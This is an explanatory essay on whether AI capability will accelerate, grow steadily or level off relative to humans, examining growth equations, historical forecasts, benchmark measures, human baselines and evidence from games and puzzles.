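# Will AI Capability Accelerate, Grow Steadily or Level Off Relative to Human Intelligence?

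## The three curves and what each one predicts

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system depends on which tasks it can do, how hard they are and how reliably it does them. AI capability has risen quickly since the early 2010s, and most forecasters expect it to follow one of three curves relative to human ability. Some expect growth to keep speeding up until machines far exceed people. Others expect growth to continue at a steady pace, and a third group thinks it will flatten, perhaps near the level of a human expert. All three curves can fit much of the same past progress, but they differ enormously over the next twenty years.

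### Training, compute and benchmarks

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network on a vast amount of text. It predicts the next fragment, and after each error the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the next guess slightly better. In a later phase, the model attempts tasks in areas such as programming and mathematics, and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to a good result. Nobody programs the resulting skills by hand or can predict exactly which ones a training run will produce, so developers have to test for them.

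Computing power, or compute, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train and run a model. More compute allows a bigger network and more training data, and developers also use it after training to run the model longer on each answer. Compute costs money, so the pace of AI progress depends partly on investors. Better algorithms achieve better results with the same number of operations.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most benchmarks have a maximum score, and once the best models come close to it, their scores are too similar to show which model is more capable. This is called saturation. If scores on one benchmark stop rising, it may therefore mean only that its tasks have become too easy for the best models.

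### One equation, and a second with a ceiling

Let C stand for capability on some stated measure. A good part of the argument about AI's future fits into one equation for how fast C grows:

dC/dt = kC^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes how strongly existing capability affects further growth, and it largely determines the shape of the curve. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) used the same equation, with different letters, to compare growth models from several decades.

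With p = 1, capability shows steady exponential growth. It grows by the same percentage every year and doubles every 0.69/k years for as long as the equation holds.

With p above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as C rises. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, a factor smaller than one. Doubling times that shrink by a fixed factor add up to a finite total, so C passes every finite value before a definite date. If C starts at 1, that date is 1/((p−1)k) years away.

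When p is below 1, the factor 2^(1−p) exceeds 1, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Capability still grows without limit. When p = 0, the curve is a straight line.

A real ceiling needs another equation, the logistic:

dC/dt = kC(1 − C/K)

Here K is the ceiling. Growth is nearly exponential while C is much smaller than K, because the term in brackets is close to 1. As C approaches K, that term shrinks and growth slows towards zero, which produces the S-curve.

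The table shows how many years each doubling takes when C starts at 1 and k is set so that the steady curve doubles once a year. The ceiling in the last column is 100.

| Doubling | p = 1 | p = 1.2 | p = 0.5 | Logistic, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| 2 to 4 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.69 | 1.03 |
| 4 to 8 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 2.39 | 1.06 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 3.38 | 1.13 |
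| 16 to 32 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 4.78 | 1.30 |
| 32 to 64 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 6.76 | 1.92 |
| 64 to 128 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 9.56 | never |

The logistic curve takes 3.1 years to complete its first three doublings and the steady curve takes 3.0, so nobody could tell them apart in noisy data, even though the logistic curve later levels off. The accelerating curve also starts modestly, but even an exponent of 1.2 sends C to infinity after 7.2 years. The first 32-fold gain takes half of that time.

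Whether capability accelerates, grows steadily or levels off depends on the scale used to measure it, so "accelerating" has no meaning unless the scale is specified. If capability (C) grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and the same progress can look explosive on a linear scale and steady on a logarithmic one.

### Where the accelerating curve came from

The accelerating curve began as a verbal argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines. Vinge (1993) quoted Good's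 definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His reasoning justifies putting C on the right-hand side of the equation, since capability feeds its own growth, but it doesn't determine p. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, p can be below 1, in which case the feedback doesn't produce an explosion.

Twenty years later Ray Solomonoff, who had spent most of his career on automating inductive inference, put numbers on the loop. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, treated human and artificial computer scientists as one community of size c, with c = 1 for the humans alone. He made two assumptions. The community grows at a rate R × x, where R is spending on AI and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. And x improves at a percentage rate proportional to c, because more computer scientists make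 computers better faster. He calibrated the second assumption so that an all-human community doubles x every four years. Together the two give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R, with A = 0.173

When c is large, the squared term dominates, which gives the p = 2 case. Solomonoff estimated that if a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equivalent to a tenth of the human community, c becomes infinite in about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes only about 21 years. The timing depends much less on spending than on the squared term, which comes from assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of improvement, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

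Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the Singularity, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave no equation, and Sandberg points out that whether Vinge's account leads to infinity or only to faster and faster growth depends on which equation is used. The name has also become ambiguous. Sandberg lists nine meanings for it, including literally infinite progress, which he says few if any people find plausible.

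Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, based his case for acceleration on data. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculating machines across the twentieth century. The doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. Kurzweil called this "double" exponential growth. Unlike growth with p > 1, it does not become infinite at any date, because the doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Kurzweil said explicitly that growth rates stay finite. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg reports, he also said that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify on theoretical grounds.

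Sandberg found this restraint a little arbitrary. Kurzweil's model assumes that computing resources grow at a fixed exponential rate set outside the model, but growing knowledge would presumably raise those resources too, and the model would then reach infinity again. A more basic limitation is that Kurzweil's data on 49 machines show how much computing a dollar buys, not how much AI capability each extra unit of computing yields.

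### Why every curve has to bend

No real quantity reaches infinity. Solomonoff said that an infinity in science usually means the equations break down near that point, and he replaced the infinity in his own formula with a growth factor of at least 100. Sandberg compares this to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities but still work far from them.

Physics also sets limits, though they are generous. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any growth that needs material resources must eventually slow to about that rate. Sandberg also cites a bound on information storage of roughly 10^43 bits for an object of one kilogram and one metre. These limits rule out endless steady exponential growth as well as an explosion.

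World population is an example of an accelerating curve that bent. Several researchers fitted it to the formula N = C/(T − t), where C is here a constant. This is the p = 2 curve, which predicts infinitely many people at date T. The fit looked good for a long stretch of history, but population has fallen below the curve since about 1970.

So AI capability can't accelerate forever either. People disagree about how far above human level it will be when the acceleration ends. The same early data can be consistent with a ceiling slightly above the best experts or one a million times higher.

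### Where the levelling-off curve came from

Theodore Modis, a physicist and business forecaster, built the best-known case for an early bend. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he argued that every exponential in a real growth process is part of a logistic curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he tried to estimate how much growth remains once a trend starts to look explosive. A logistic at 13% of its ceiling is about 15% away from the matching exponential, which he took as the point where nobody could still confuse the two. At that point the ceiling is a little over seven times the current level, which would be a lot of growth but not a Singularity.

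The arithmetic is right, but it is hard to know when a process has reached 13% of its ceiling. Modis argued that a process below 10% of its final size cannot yet have a serious effect on society, and he compared it to a tree seedling, which is easy to trample while it is small. He added three cases, United States oil production, transistor counts and world population, where he placed the start of the explosive phase at 7 to 13% of the ceiling. These cases are weak support for a general law because he had to estimate the ceilings himself. The evidence that distinguishes an S-curve from an exponential also comes late. In his oil example, an exponential fitted the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as the S-curve did.

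Fitted ceilings can also move when conditions change. Modis forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33% of the population, but conceded in the next paragraph that this could not last once Africa, China and India had the infrastructure. Kurzweil's answer to the S-curve objection is much the same. He agreed that each technology reaches a limit, but argued that another then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced transistors. Modis replied that a chain of S-curves has an overall S-curve of its own. That is quite possibly true, but it doesn't help locate the overall ceiling.

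In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need for the next step. They called this the "complexity brake". It is an argument for p below 1 in the equation, with no fixed ceiling, and they accepted that a singularity might come one day. They applied the brake to brain science because they believed that nobody could write the software for human-level AI without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. That premise has held up poorly, since training has produced systems with wide-ranging abilities while the science of cognition remains far from complete. The brake could still apply to AI research, where later improvements may take more effort than earlier ones.

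François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in his essay *The Singularity is not coming* that science advances in a straight line even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially, and that a self-improving AI would stagnate for similar reasons. If he is right about science, a field needs exponentially more researchers just to keep its rate of discovery constant. His conclusion depends on a measurement of the progress of science as a whole, and it is not clear how anyone would make one.

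### Where the steady curve came from

Less has been written in favour of steady growth, perhaps because people assume it when they have no theory. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, fitted the output of the human economy over two million years with three exponential modes. These were hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The growth rate was roughly constant within each mode, then switched quite abruptly to one more than a hundred times faster. On this view, AI might bring another switch, to doubling times measured in months, after which the growth rate would be steady again.

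In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that change will be gradual. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which people still regard as normal, and contrast this with the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, took them to expect a continuous climb towards human-like general ability over a few decades, and reasonably questioned whether "normal" was the right word for that. In a later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they warned against adopting their view out of disappointment with a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The same caution seems right for any of the three curves, since one release is only one data point.

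Steady growth in AI capability can still surprise people. Sandberg describes a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. Observers barely notice the early progress because they are poor at telling apart levels of intelligence far below their own. The line then crosses the fairly narrow human range and continues above it. People would experience this as a sudden leap even though the rate of growth had not changed, so surprise is weak evidence of acceleration.

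### What would tell the curves apart

The curves make different predictions about doubling times, and the levelling-off curve makes a further one about ceilings.

- On an accelerating curve, doubling times keep shrinking. One drop is not enough. If companies double their spending once and k rises, the doubling time falls once and then stays put, which looks like a switch between two of Hanson's modes.
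- On a steady curve, the doubling time is the same in early and late data, or the yearly gain is the same if the measure is an index in points. Nothing special happens when AI passes human level.
- On a levelling-off curve, doubling times lengthen, and systems from different developers stall at about the same level of ability on many tests, including tests that still have plenty of harder questions. Without the shared stall, longer doubling times fit p below 1 equally well.

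Vinge described what would happen if his forecast was wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work it required, leaving very powerful machines that never "woke up".

All three predictions treat k as a constant, but in AI it has grown because spending on chips and researchers has soared. Capability can rise steadily even when p is well below 1, as long as spending keeps growing. The observed curve would then bend downward when spending stopped growing, regardless of what machines could achieve in principle.

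Judging which curve AI is on therefore takes more than drawing a line through some scores. The work divides into these steps, and a mistake early on spoils what comes later:

1. Choose a measure of capability and place a stated group of people on it.
2. In fields where AI has already reached human level, check whether it stopped there.
3. Fit curves to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.
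4. Look for a change of pace in scores that combine many benchmarks.
5. Work out how much of the growth came from buying more compute.
6. Find the conditions under which AI research done by AI would speed itself up.
7. Measure how much AI speeds up that research already.
8. Compare the test scores with what the systems achieve in real work.
9. Score the forecasts that people made from each curve.

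## Choosing a measure and placing human level on it

Intelligence has no natural unit, so no instrument can measure how much smarter one AI system is than another in the way a thermometer measures differences in temperature. People therefore measure something related, such as the share of exam questions a system gets right, and treat its curve as the curve of capability. The choice of measure can determine the shape of that curve before anyone looks at the data.

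### One history, several shapes

Two measures dominate the current argument. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. The time horizon is the length of task that a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam gave the rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at an 80% success rate.

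Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the pace of the best models since April 2024 at about 15 points a year. Fifteen points correspond to three doublings of task length, an eightfold increase. The table shows a hypothetical series of models improving at that pace, starting from 150 points and a horizon of one hour. Its last column gives their scores on one benchmark, where score = 1/(1 + e^(−(index − 165)/7.5)), so a model with 165 points gets half the questions right.

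| Year | Index | 80% time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour | 12% |
| 1 | 165 | 8 hours | 50% |
| 2 | 180 | 64 hours | 88% |
| 3 | 195 | 512 hours | 98% |
| 4 | 210 | 4,096 hours | 99.8% |

All three columns describe the same models, but the index rises in a straight line, task length grows exponentially from an hour to about two years of full-time work, and the benchmark score follows an S-curve. Transforming the index can even produce an accelerating curve, since 1/(225 − index) doubles between years one and three, doubles again by year four, and becomes infinite in year five.

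That last measure is contrived, but the same method can give any series that keeps rising the shape of any other rising curve. It replaces each level of the series with the height of the other curve at the time the series reached that level. The new scale ranks every model exactly as the old one did.

Naam's rule is also approximate. A gain of 15 points a year would mean 13-fold growth in task length if each doubling took four points, but a little under sixfold growth if each took six.

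*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the argument furthest. It argues that the familiar graphs of the index and the time horizon are essentially one picture with a transformed axis, and that neither measures capability itself. This seems right about rates of growth, but some facts are the same on any scale that keeps scores in the same order: which of two models scores higher, whether progress has stopped completely, the date on which AI passes a stated group of people on a stated task, and the number of years it takes to get from one marked level to another.

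### What each measure can show

A percentage score has to flatten as it nears 100%, so flattening there doesn't show that AI progress has slowed. Suppose a model gets 20% of the questions wrong and its successors halve that error rate every year. The scores would be 80%, 90%, 95% and 97.5%. The yearly gain shrinks from 10 points to 2.5, even though the error rate keeps falling by half. Scores near zero can also hide progress, because models may improve for years before they solve their first question. Percentages are still good for ranking models that score in the middle of the range.

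Elo ratings, familiar from chess, give equal gaps a definite meaning. The gap between two players fixes the expected odds, with a draw counting as half a win:

odds = 10^(gap/400)

A gap of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds in favour of the stronger player anywhere on the scale, so a steady yearly gain in points means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. But Elo measures only how often one competitor beats another. A model that beats another 999 times in 1,000 at coding contests is not a thousand times better at programming. Even in chess, Elo becomes less informative near perfect play, because the best engines draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers use unbalanced ones to separate them.

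The time horizon has a true zero and an easily understood unit, so forecasters can use it to ask when AI will manage a month of programming. But taking it literally leads to strange comparisons. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes at 50% success and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719 minutes. That 426-minute increase would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

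The essay suggests that the time a person needs may rise exponentially with the difficulty of a task, as it does from multiplication tables to a doctoral exam in mathematics. Equal steps in ability would then multiply task length by equal factors, and the exponential would come from how people slow down on hard tasks. That is plausible, since completion times on tests vary by multiples between people, but it doesn't make task length the wrong measure of how much paid work AI can take over.

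The time horizon can also accelerate simply because of how it is defined. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system that can complete every task human experts can, at the stated success rate, has an infinite horizon by definition. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially beforehand, whether or not research sped up.

The ECI has no maximum and covers more kinds of task than METR's suite, which leans heavily towards software. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Percentage comparisons need a true zero, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% more capable or to say that the ECI is growing exponentially. Epoch intends equal gaps to represent equally impressive gains, but the spacing depends on the S-shaped formula it assumes for every benchmark, and other formulas could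 fit the scores as well. A change in the index's slope is therefore evidence of a change of pace if one accepts the formula. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* preferred the index to the time horizon as a measure of general ability because it draws on broader data, but conceded that the axis is hard to read for anyone who doesn't already know the scale.

Economic output avoids some of this because dollars have a true zero and labour has an hourly price. The forum essay suggests that money may be the least bad measure. But money can exaggerate small differences in ability. Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than other professional footballers, yet the best players can earn many times more than the rest because the winners take most of the prizes. AI revenue is a good measure of what AI is worth to buyers but a poor measure of what it can do, since revenue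 rises when more firms adopt a model that hasn't changed and can fall in a price war while the models improve.

### Which humans?

"Human level" can mean the level of the average person, an expert, the best expert or a team, and AI may pass these levels decades apart. Chess gives the clearest numbers. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives Elo ratings of 800 for a beginner, 1500 for the average player, 2200 for a professional and 2882 for the highest-rated player in history. By the formula above, the professional is a 56 to 1 favourite against the average player, and the record holder is a 51 to 1 favourite against the professional. A machine that has just reached professional level is therefore still far from the best human. The 1500 rating is for the average player, not the average person, who may barely know the rules.

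Comparing a model with a team of people sets an even higher bar on tests that cover many fields. No one person is an expert in medicine, law and particle physics, so a model could beat every individual on such a test and still lose to a panel of specialists.

Developers tested some programs only against experts, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes, so there is no way to tell when those programs passed a beginner or an average player. Outperforming people at one task also doesn't place a system above them in general. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, observes that the usual single scale ranks narrow AI below humans, even when it outperforms them at its task, because humans can do so many other things.

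### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky's sketch of a steady rise that feels like a sudden leap works only if the distance from an average person to a genius is small. He defends that premise in *My Childhood Role Model* by drawing a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near its left end. The last two are very close together, and a long stretch to the right is empty. He reasons that the two humans share one brain design, with perhaps a few minor genetic differences, while the brain designs of humans and chimpanzees differ much more. When he showed the diagram in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

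The two men could not settle this from the diagram because its line has no units. Einstein may have been slightly more intelligent than other people, with small differences in intelligence making an enormous difference to what someone achieves in physics. The same facts would also fit if he was vastly more intelligent and achievement in physics is proportional to intelligence.

The human range also looks wider on some measures than on others, wide in what people produce but narrow in many of their basic abilities. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, and a Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. A commenter on *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum?* cites Wechsler's 1935 survey of abilities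 with natural units, including running, in which the best and worst of a thousand people often differed only two- or threefold.

Crossing times are a better test. If the human range is narrow compared with the space below it, machines should spend far longer reaching the bottom of the range than crossing it. Both periods run between dated events, so no change of scale affects them. AI Impacts compiled these histories:

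| Task | First attempt to beginner or untrained level | From there to the best measured human |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Draughts | under 10 years | about 38 years, at least 33 (to 1994) |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| Image recognition | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) |

The board games are strong evidence against the claim that human ability spans a narrow range. AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level at StarCraft, a video game, according to AI Impacts (2020). Image recognition fits Yudkowsky's view much better.

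The dates are rough, but errors of a few years would not make a crossing of thirty or forty years brief. The chess history starts from a 1957 program whose rating of about 800 has no clear source. Depending on the criterion, it ends in 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, or in 2006, when the top machine rating of 2902 passed Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts uses the later date. For draughts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) uses a 1994 match between the program Chinook and the champion, Marion Tinsley, whom Chinook never beat. They drew six games before illness forced Tinsley to withdraw. For Go, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses for the early programs because they did not play in human tournaments.

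It is harder to say how far these histories apply to general-purpose AI. The time progress takes depends partly on effort, and early game programmers had tiny computers and little money compared with AI companies today. Chess programs may have reached beginner level at once because any program that can play at all already contains the rules.

The biological argument for a quick crossing has a separate weakness. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike but reach very different speeds. One crawls because its fuel tank is broken, and an afternoon's repair makes it fast. An engineer whose first car crawls may need another two centuries to build a fast one. Similarly, a less intelligent person may have an excellent brain design with some harmful mutations, and evolution would produce that variation however hard it was to invent a better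 design.

Grace's argument shows that the similarity of human brains is only weak evidence for a fast crossing. Neural networks may also be a partial exception to the analogy, since developers can make a model much more capable by keeping nearly the same design, making it larger and training it for longer.

### How human baselines mislead

The human level in a comparison is also a measurement, and often a much worse one than the AI score. In image recognition, where the crossing was quick, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the untrained level on just five people, drawn from the researchers and a few friends, who labelled images with five guesses per image. They got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. The 2012 network AlexNet, at 84.7%, beat the median but not the best of the five. For the top level, AI Impacts used the better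 of two trained annotators, who had an error rate of 5.1%. The top level in chess comes from the best of a vast number of players, so the three-year crossing in image recognition and the 49-year crossing in chess don't measure the same thing. Beating this annotator also didn't mean matching human sight, because people still outperformed the models in real-world applications, according to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), on research at MIT.

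Another common fault is to time people who don't know the material. METR recorded how long its own staff took to fix problems in code they maintained, then gave the problems to skilled outside contractors. Kwa and colleagues report only four timed pairs:

| Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 |
| 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 5.5 |
| 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 |
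| 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 |

The third contractor worked on a slightly different version of the problem, and the second one's solution still needed changes. Four pairs are too few for a reliable average, but the gap is large. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes on METR's main tasks, which were mostly timed on people without inside knowledge. Dividing that by the 5-to-18-fold gap gives 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. The correction equals 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 16 to 29 months at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues measured. It delays every milestone but doesn't change the doubling time if the ratio is the same for short and long tasks. If inside knowledge matters more on long projects, the correction also changes the shape of the curve.

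METR's pay scheme also matters, because it made it profitable for contractors to give up early on a hard task and move on to one where they expected to earn more. Although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, their 50% time horizon was about an hour and a half, which Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low. Setting human level there would make AI look better relative to humans than it is. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for using these imperfect human results anyway, because people also fail more often as tasks get longer, and a fixed success rate ignores that. The argument is sound in principle, but it relies heavily on results from contractors who had a financial reason to quit.

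Small incentives can affect accuracy even on short questions. In pilots for *ChatBench* (2025), a study of people answering benchmark questions alone and with AI help, mean accuracy was higher when people were offered a bonus for correct answers in 19 of 27 comparisons. The improvement was small, and some of the comparisons involved AI help.

METR also calculated task lengths from successful attempts only, 286 out of roughly 460. This makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed more time tended to drop out. For 21 tasks without a successful attempt, METR estimated the length. Including the time spent reading instructions makes tasks look longer, and this reading takes up a quarter to three quarters of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes. Because the first error mostly affects long tasks and the second mostly affects short ones, both could make progress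 look slower than it is.

### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down the question first. "When will AI do a month of an expert's programming?" calls for task length, while "which model is better overall?" needs only a ranking.
2. Check that the measure has room above the best current system, and state whether its gaps and ratios mean anything.
3. Name the human group and mark more than one level if the data allow it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, under what conditions, and how their test differed from the AI's. Add what they earned for a correct answer and how well they knew the material.
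4. Plot the data on at least two reasonable scales. To see whether AlexNet was a sudden jump, AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* checked the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse, and found no jump equal to more than ten years of earlier progress on any of them.
5. Never write "accelerating" or "levelling off" without the name of the scale.

Several signs suggest that the choice was a bad one:

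- The best systems crowd near the maximum. METR extended its task suite in January 2026, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new version as nearly saturated.
- Results move when the tasks change but the models don't. With the extended suite, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) cut its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The ratio between GPT-5 and the second of those versions grew 3.6-fold as a result.
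- The date of "human level" shifts by years when another equally reasonable group of people takes the test.
- The curve bends only on one scale, and nobody can explain why that scale suits the question better than the others.

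## Testing whether AI stops at human level

Some people who expect AI to level off think it will get close to the best people but never pass them. This claim can be tested now, because AI has already reached human scores in many fields. If the claim is right, progress across these fields should stall at or just below the best human score for several generations of models. A short stay near the human score is weak evidence, since any curve that rises past that score has to pass through it.

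### Can an imitator beat the people it imitates?

The best argument that AI will stop at human level is that language models' basic training rewards them for predicting what a person wrote next, including any mistakes. A model that predicted human text perfectly would therefore seem to be only as good as the people who wrote it.

Training on human text may not limit AI to human level, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. A chemist can measure a melting point and copy the number into a paper, but a model can reliably predict that number only if it has learned it or can infer it. The text also comes from many authors who don't all make the same mistakes, so a model trained on it may avoid some of the errors that individual authors make.

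In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of learning from many people. They trained small neural networks to predict the next character in records of chess games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, and two others on games by players rated up to 1300 and up to 1500. The networks limited to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. If these ratings work like Elo ratings, a 500-point lead makes the network limited to 1000 an 18 to 1 favourite over the best players it learned from.

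The explanation is a kind of majority vote. Suppose 60% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 40% divide equally among four bad moves. A network that reproduces these proportions plays the best move 60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a network can't outperform the best expert it copies, if all the experts contribute equally. But developers can lower the "temperature" T, a setting that raises each move's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The table shows how often the network then plays the best move in this position, and in one where 60% of players fall into the same trap and only 10% find the best move.

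| Temperature | 60% of players find the best move | 60% fall into the same trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 2.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% | 0.08% |

Voting removes mistakes that differ from player to player, but it reinforces the ones most players share. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't exceed them at any temperature, and Zhang and colleagues link this to a lack of diversity in its data. All three networks ended up near 1500, so averaging seems to give a one-off gain, although the networks may also have been limited by their size, at only 50 million parameters. The experiment shows that an imitator can beat its sources, but not that imitation alone would take a system past the best people, since many amateurs are rated above 1500.

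The same paper proves that if each expert plays well in some kinds of position and randomly in the rest, a low-temperature network can beat all of them by following whichever expert is good at the current position. This may partly explain why language models outscore individual people on exams that cover many fields.

### Learning without a human example

People can train a system to do things they can't do themselves, even if they can't label the right answers, wherever there is a way to check results that doesn't depend on human judgement. In 2017 Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. It played against itself and searched through possible continuations before each move. Training brought its initial predictions of good moves closer to the results of the search, and its estimates of who was winning closer to the actual results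 of the games. The rules determined who won, so nobody had to tell it which moves were good.

AlphaZero's approach may extend well beyond the specialized tasks it mastered. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect new agents to acquire superhuman abilities by learning mostly from the results of their own actions. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the general method of learning from reward. They accept much of the imitation argument, writing that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge extracted from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). They conclude that AI can keep improving but has to learn from something else.

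Current models are already trained partly on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The computer can run a program to see whether it works, or check each step of a proof in a formal language. People have to write the problems and the checks, but nobody has to be able to find the solutions.

### Chess and Go after machines passed people

Progress in Go did not slow once machines passed the best players, as it should have if human level were a natural resting point. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that its successor AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, had beaten that version 100 games to 0 and a much improved AlphaGo 89 games to 11.

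A result of 89 to 11 corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points. A result of 100 to 0 doesn't correspond to an exact gap, but it would happen less than 5% of the time if the gap were below 600 points. Machines therefore probably gained more than 600 points in the 19 months after the match with Lee.

Chess engines also kept improving after the top machine rating passed Kasparov's in 2006, though their results against each other have since become harder to interpret. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against the engine Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. That result implies a gap of only about 50 rating points, though both programs were far stronger than any person. So many draws suggest that engines are approaching perfect play, a ceiling well above human level.

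Board games are the easiest case for learning from results, because a program can easily play millions of games and the outcome of each is clear. They show that human level is not in itself a limit for machines, but they are weak evidence about tasks where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

### Scores that flatten for other reasons

Benchmark curves often flatten near the human score, which is probably why the ceiling claim sounds plausible to people who follow AI closely. Some of this is saturation, as scores near the maximum have little room to rise, and faulty questions make scores flatten even earlier. If 5% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect system scores 95%. A system that gets 4% of the sound questions wrong scores 91.2%, and one that gets 1% wrong scores about 94%. The second makes a quarter as many mistakes, but its score is less than three points higher. A score above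 95% on such a test would be a bad sign, because the system must have given some of the key's wrong answers, perhaps after seeing them in training.

Even well-known tests often have faults. XLANG Lab addressed more than 300 issues in OSWorld, its computer-use benchmark, including ambiguous tasks and websites that had changed. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, replaced the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in its index with a refined set of 1,000 questions. It also revised ambiguous or incorrect questions in one of its own tests.

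Model scores on the repaired OSWorld show a plateau of sorts, more than ten points above the human score. People score 72.4% on the benchmark, according to gentic.news, while four Anthropic models all scored between 83.4% and 85.4% in a June 2026 table from R&D World (2026). The plateau could reflect remaining faults in the tasks or a weakness that one company's models share, but it can't be a ceiling at the level of the people who took the test.

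### Puzzles that people find easy

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a harder test of the claim because Chollet designed them around a kind of reasoning that comes easily to people and not to AI. Human test-takers averaged 60% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Models went from far below that average to far above it in about 16 months, rising from 3.0% in May 2025 to 95.0% in OpenAI's own results table of September 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives a slightly lower independent figure of 90.4% for Claude Opus 5, from tests by the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the benchmark.

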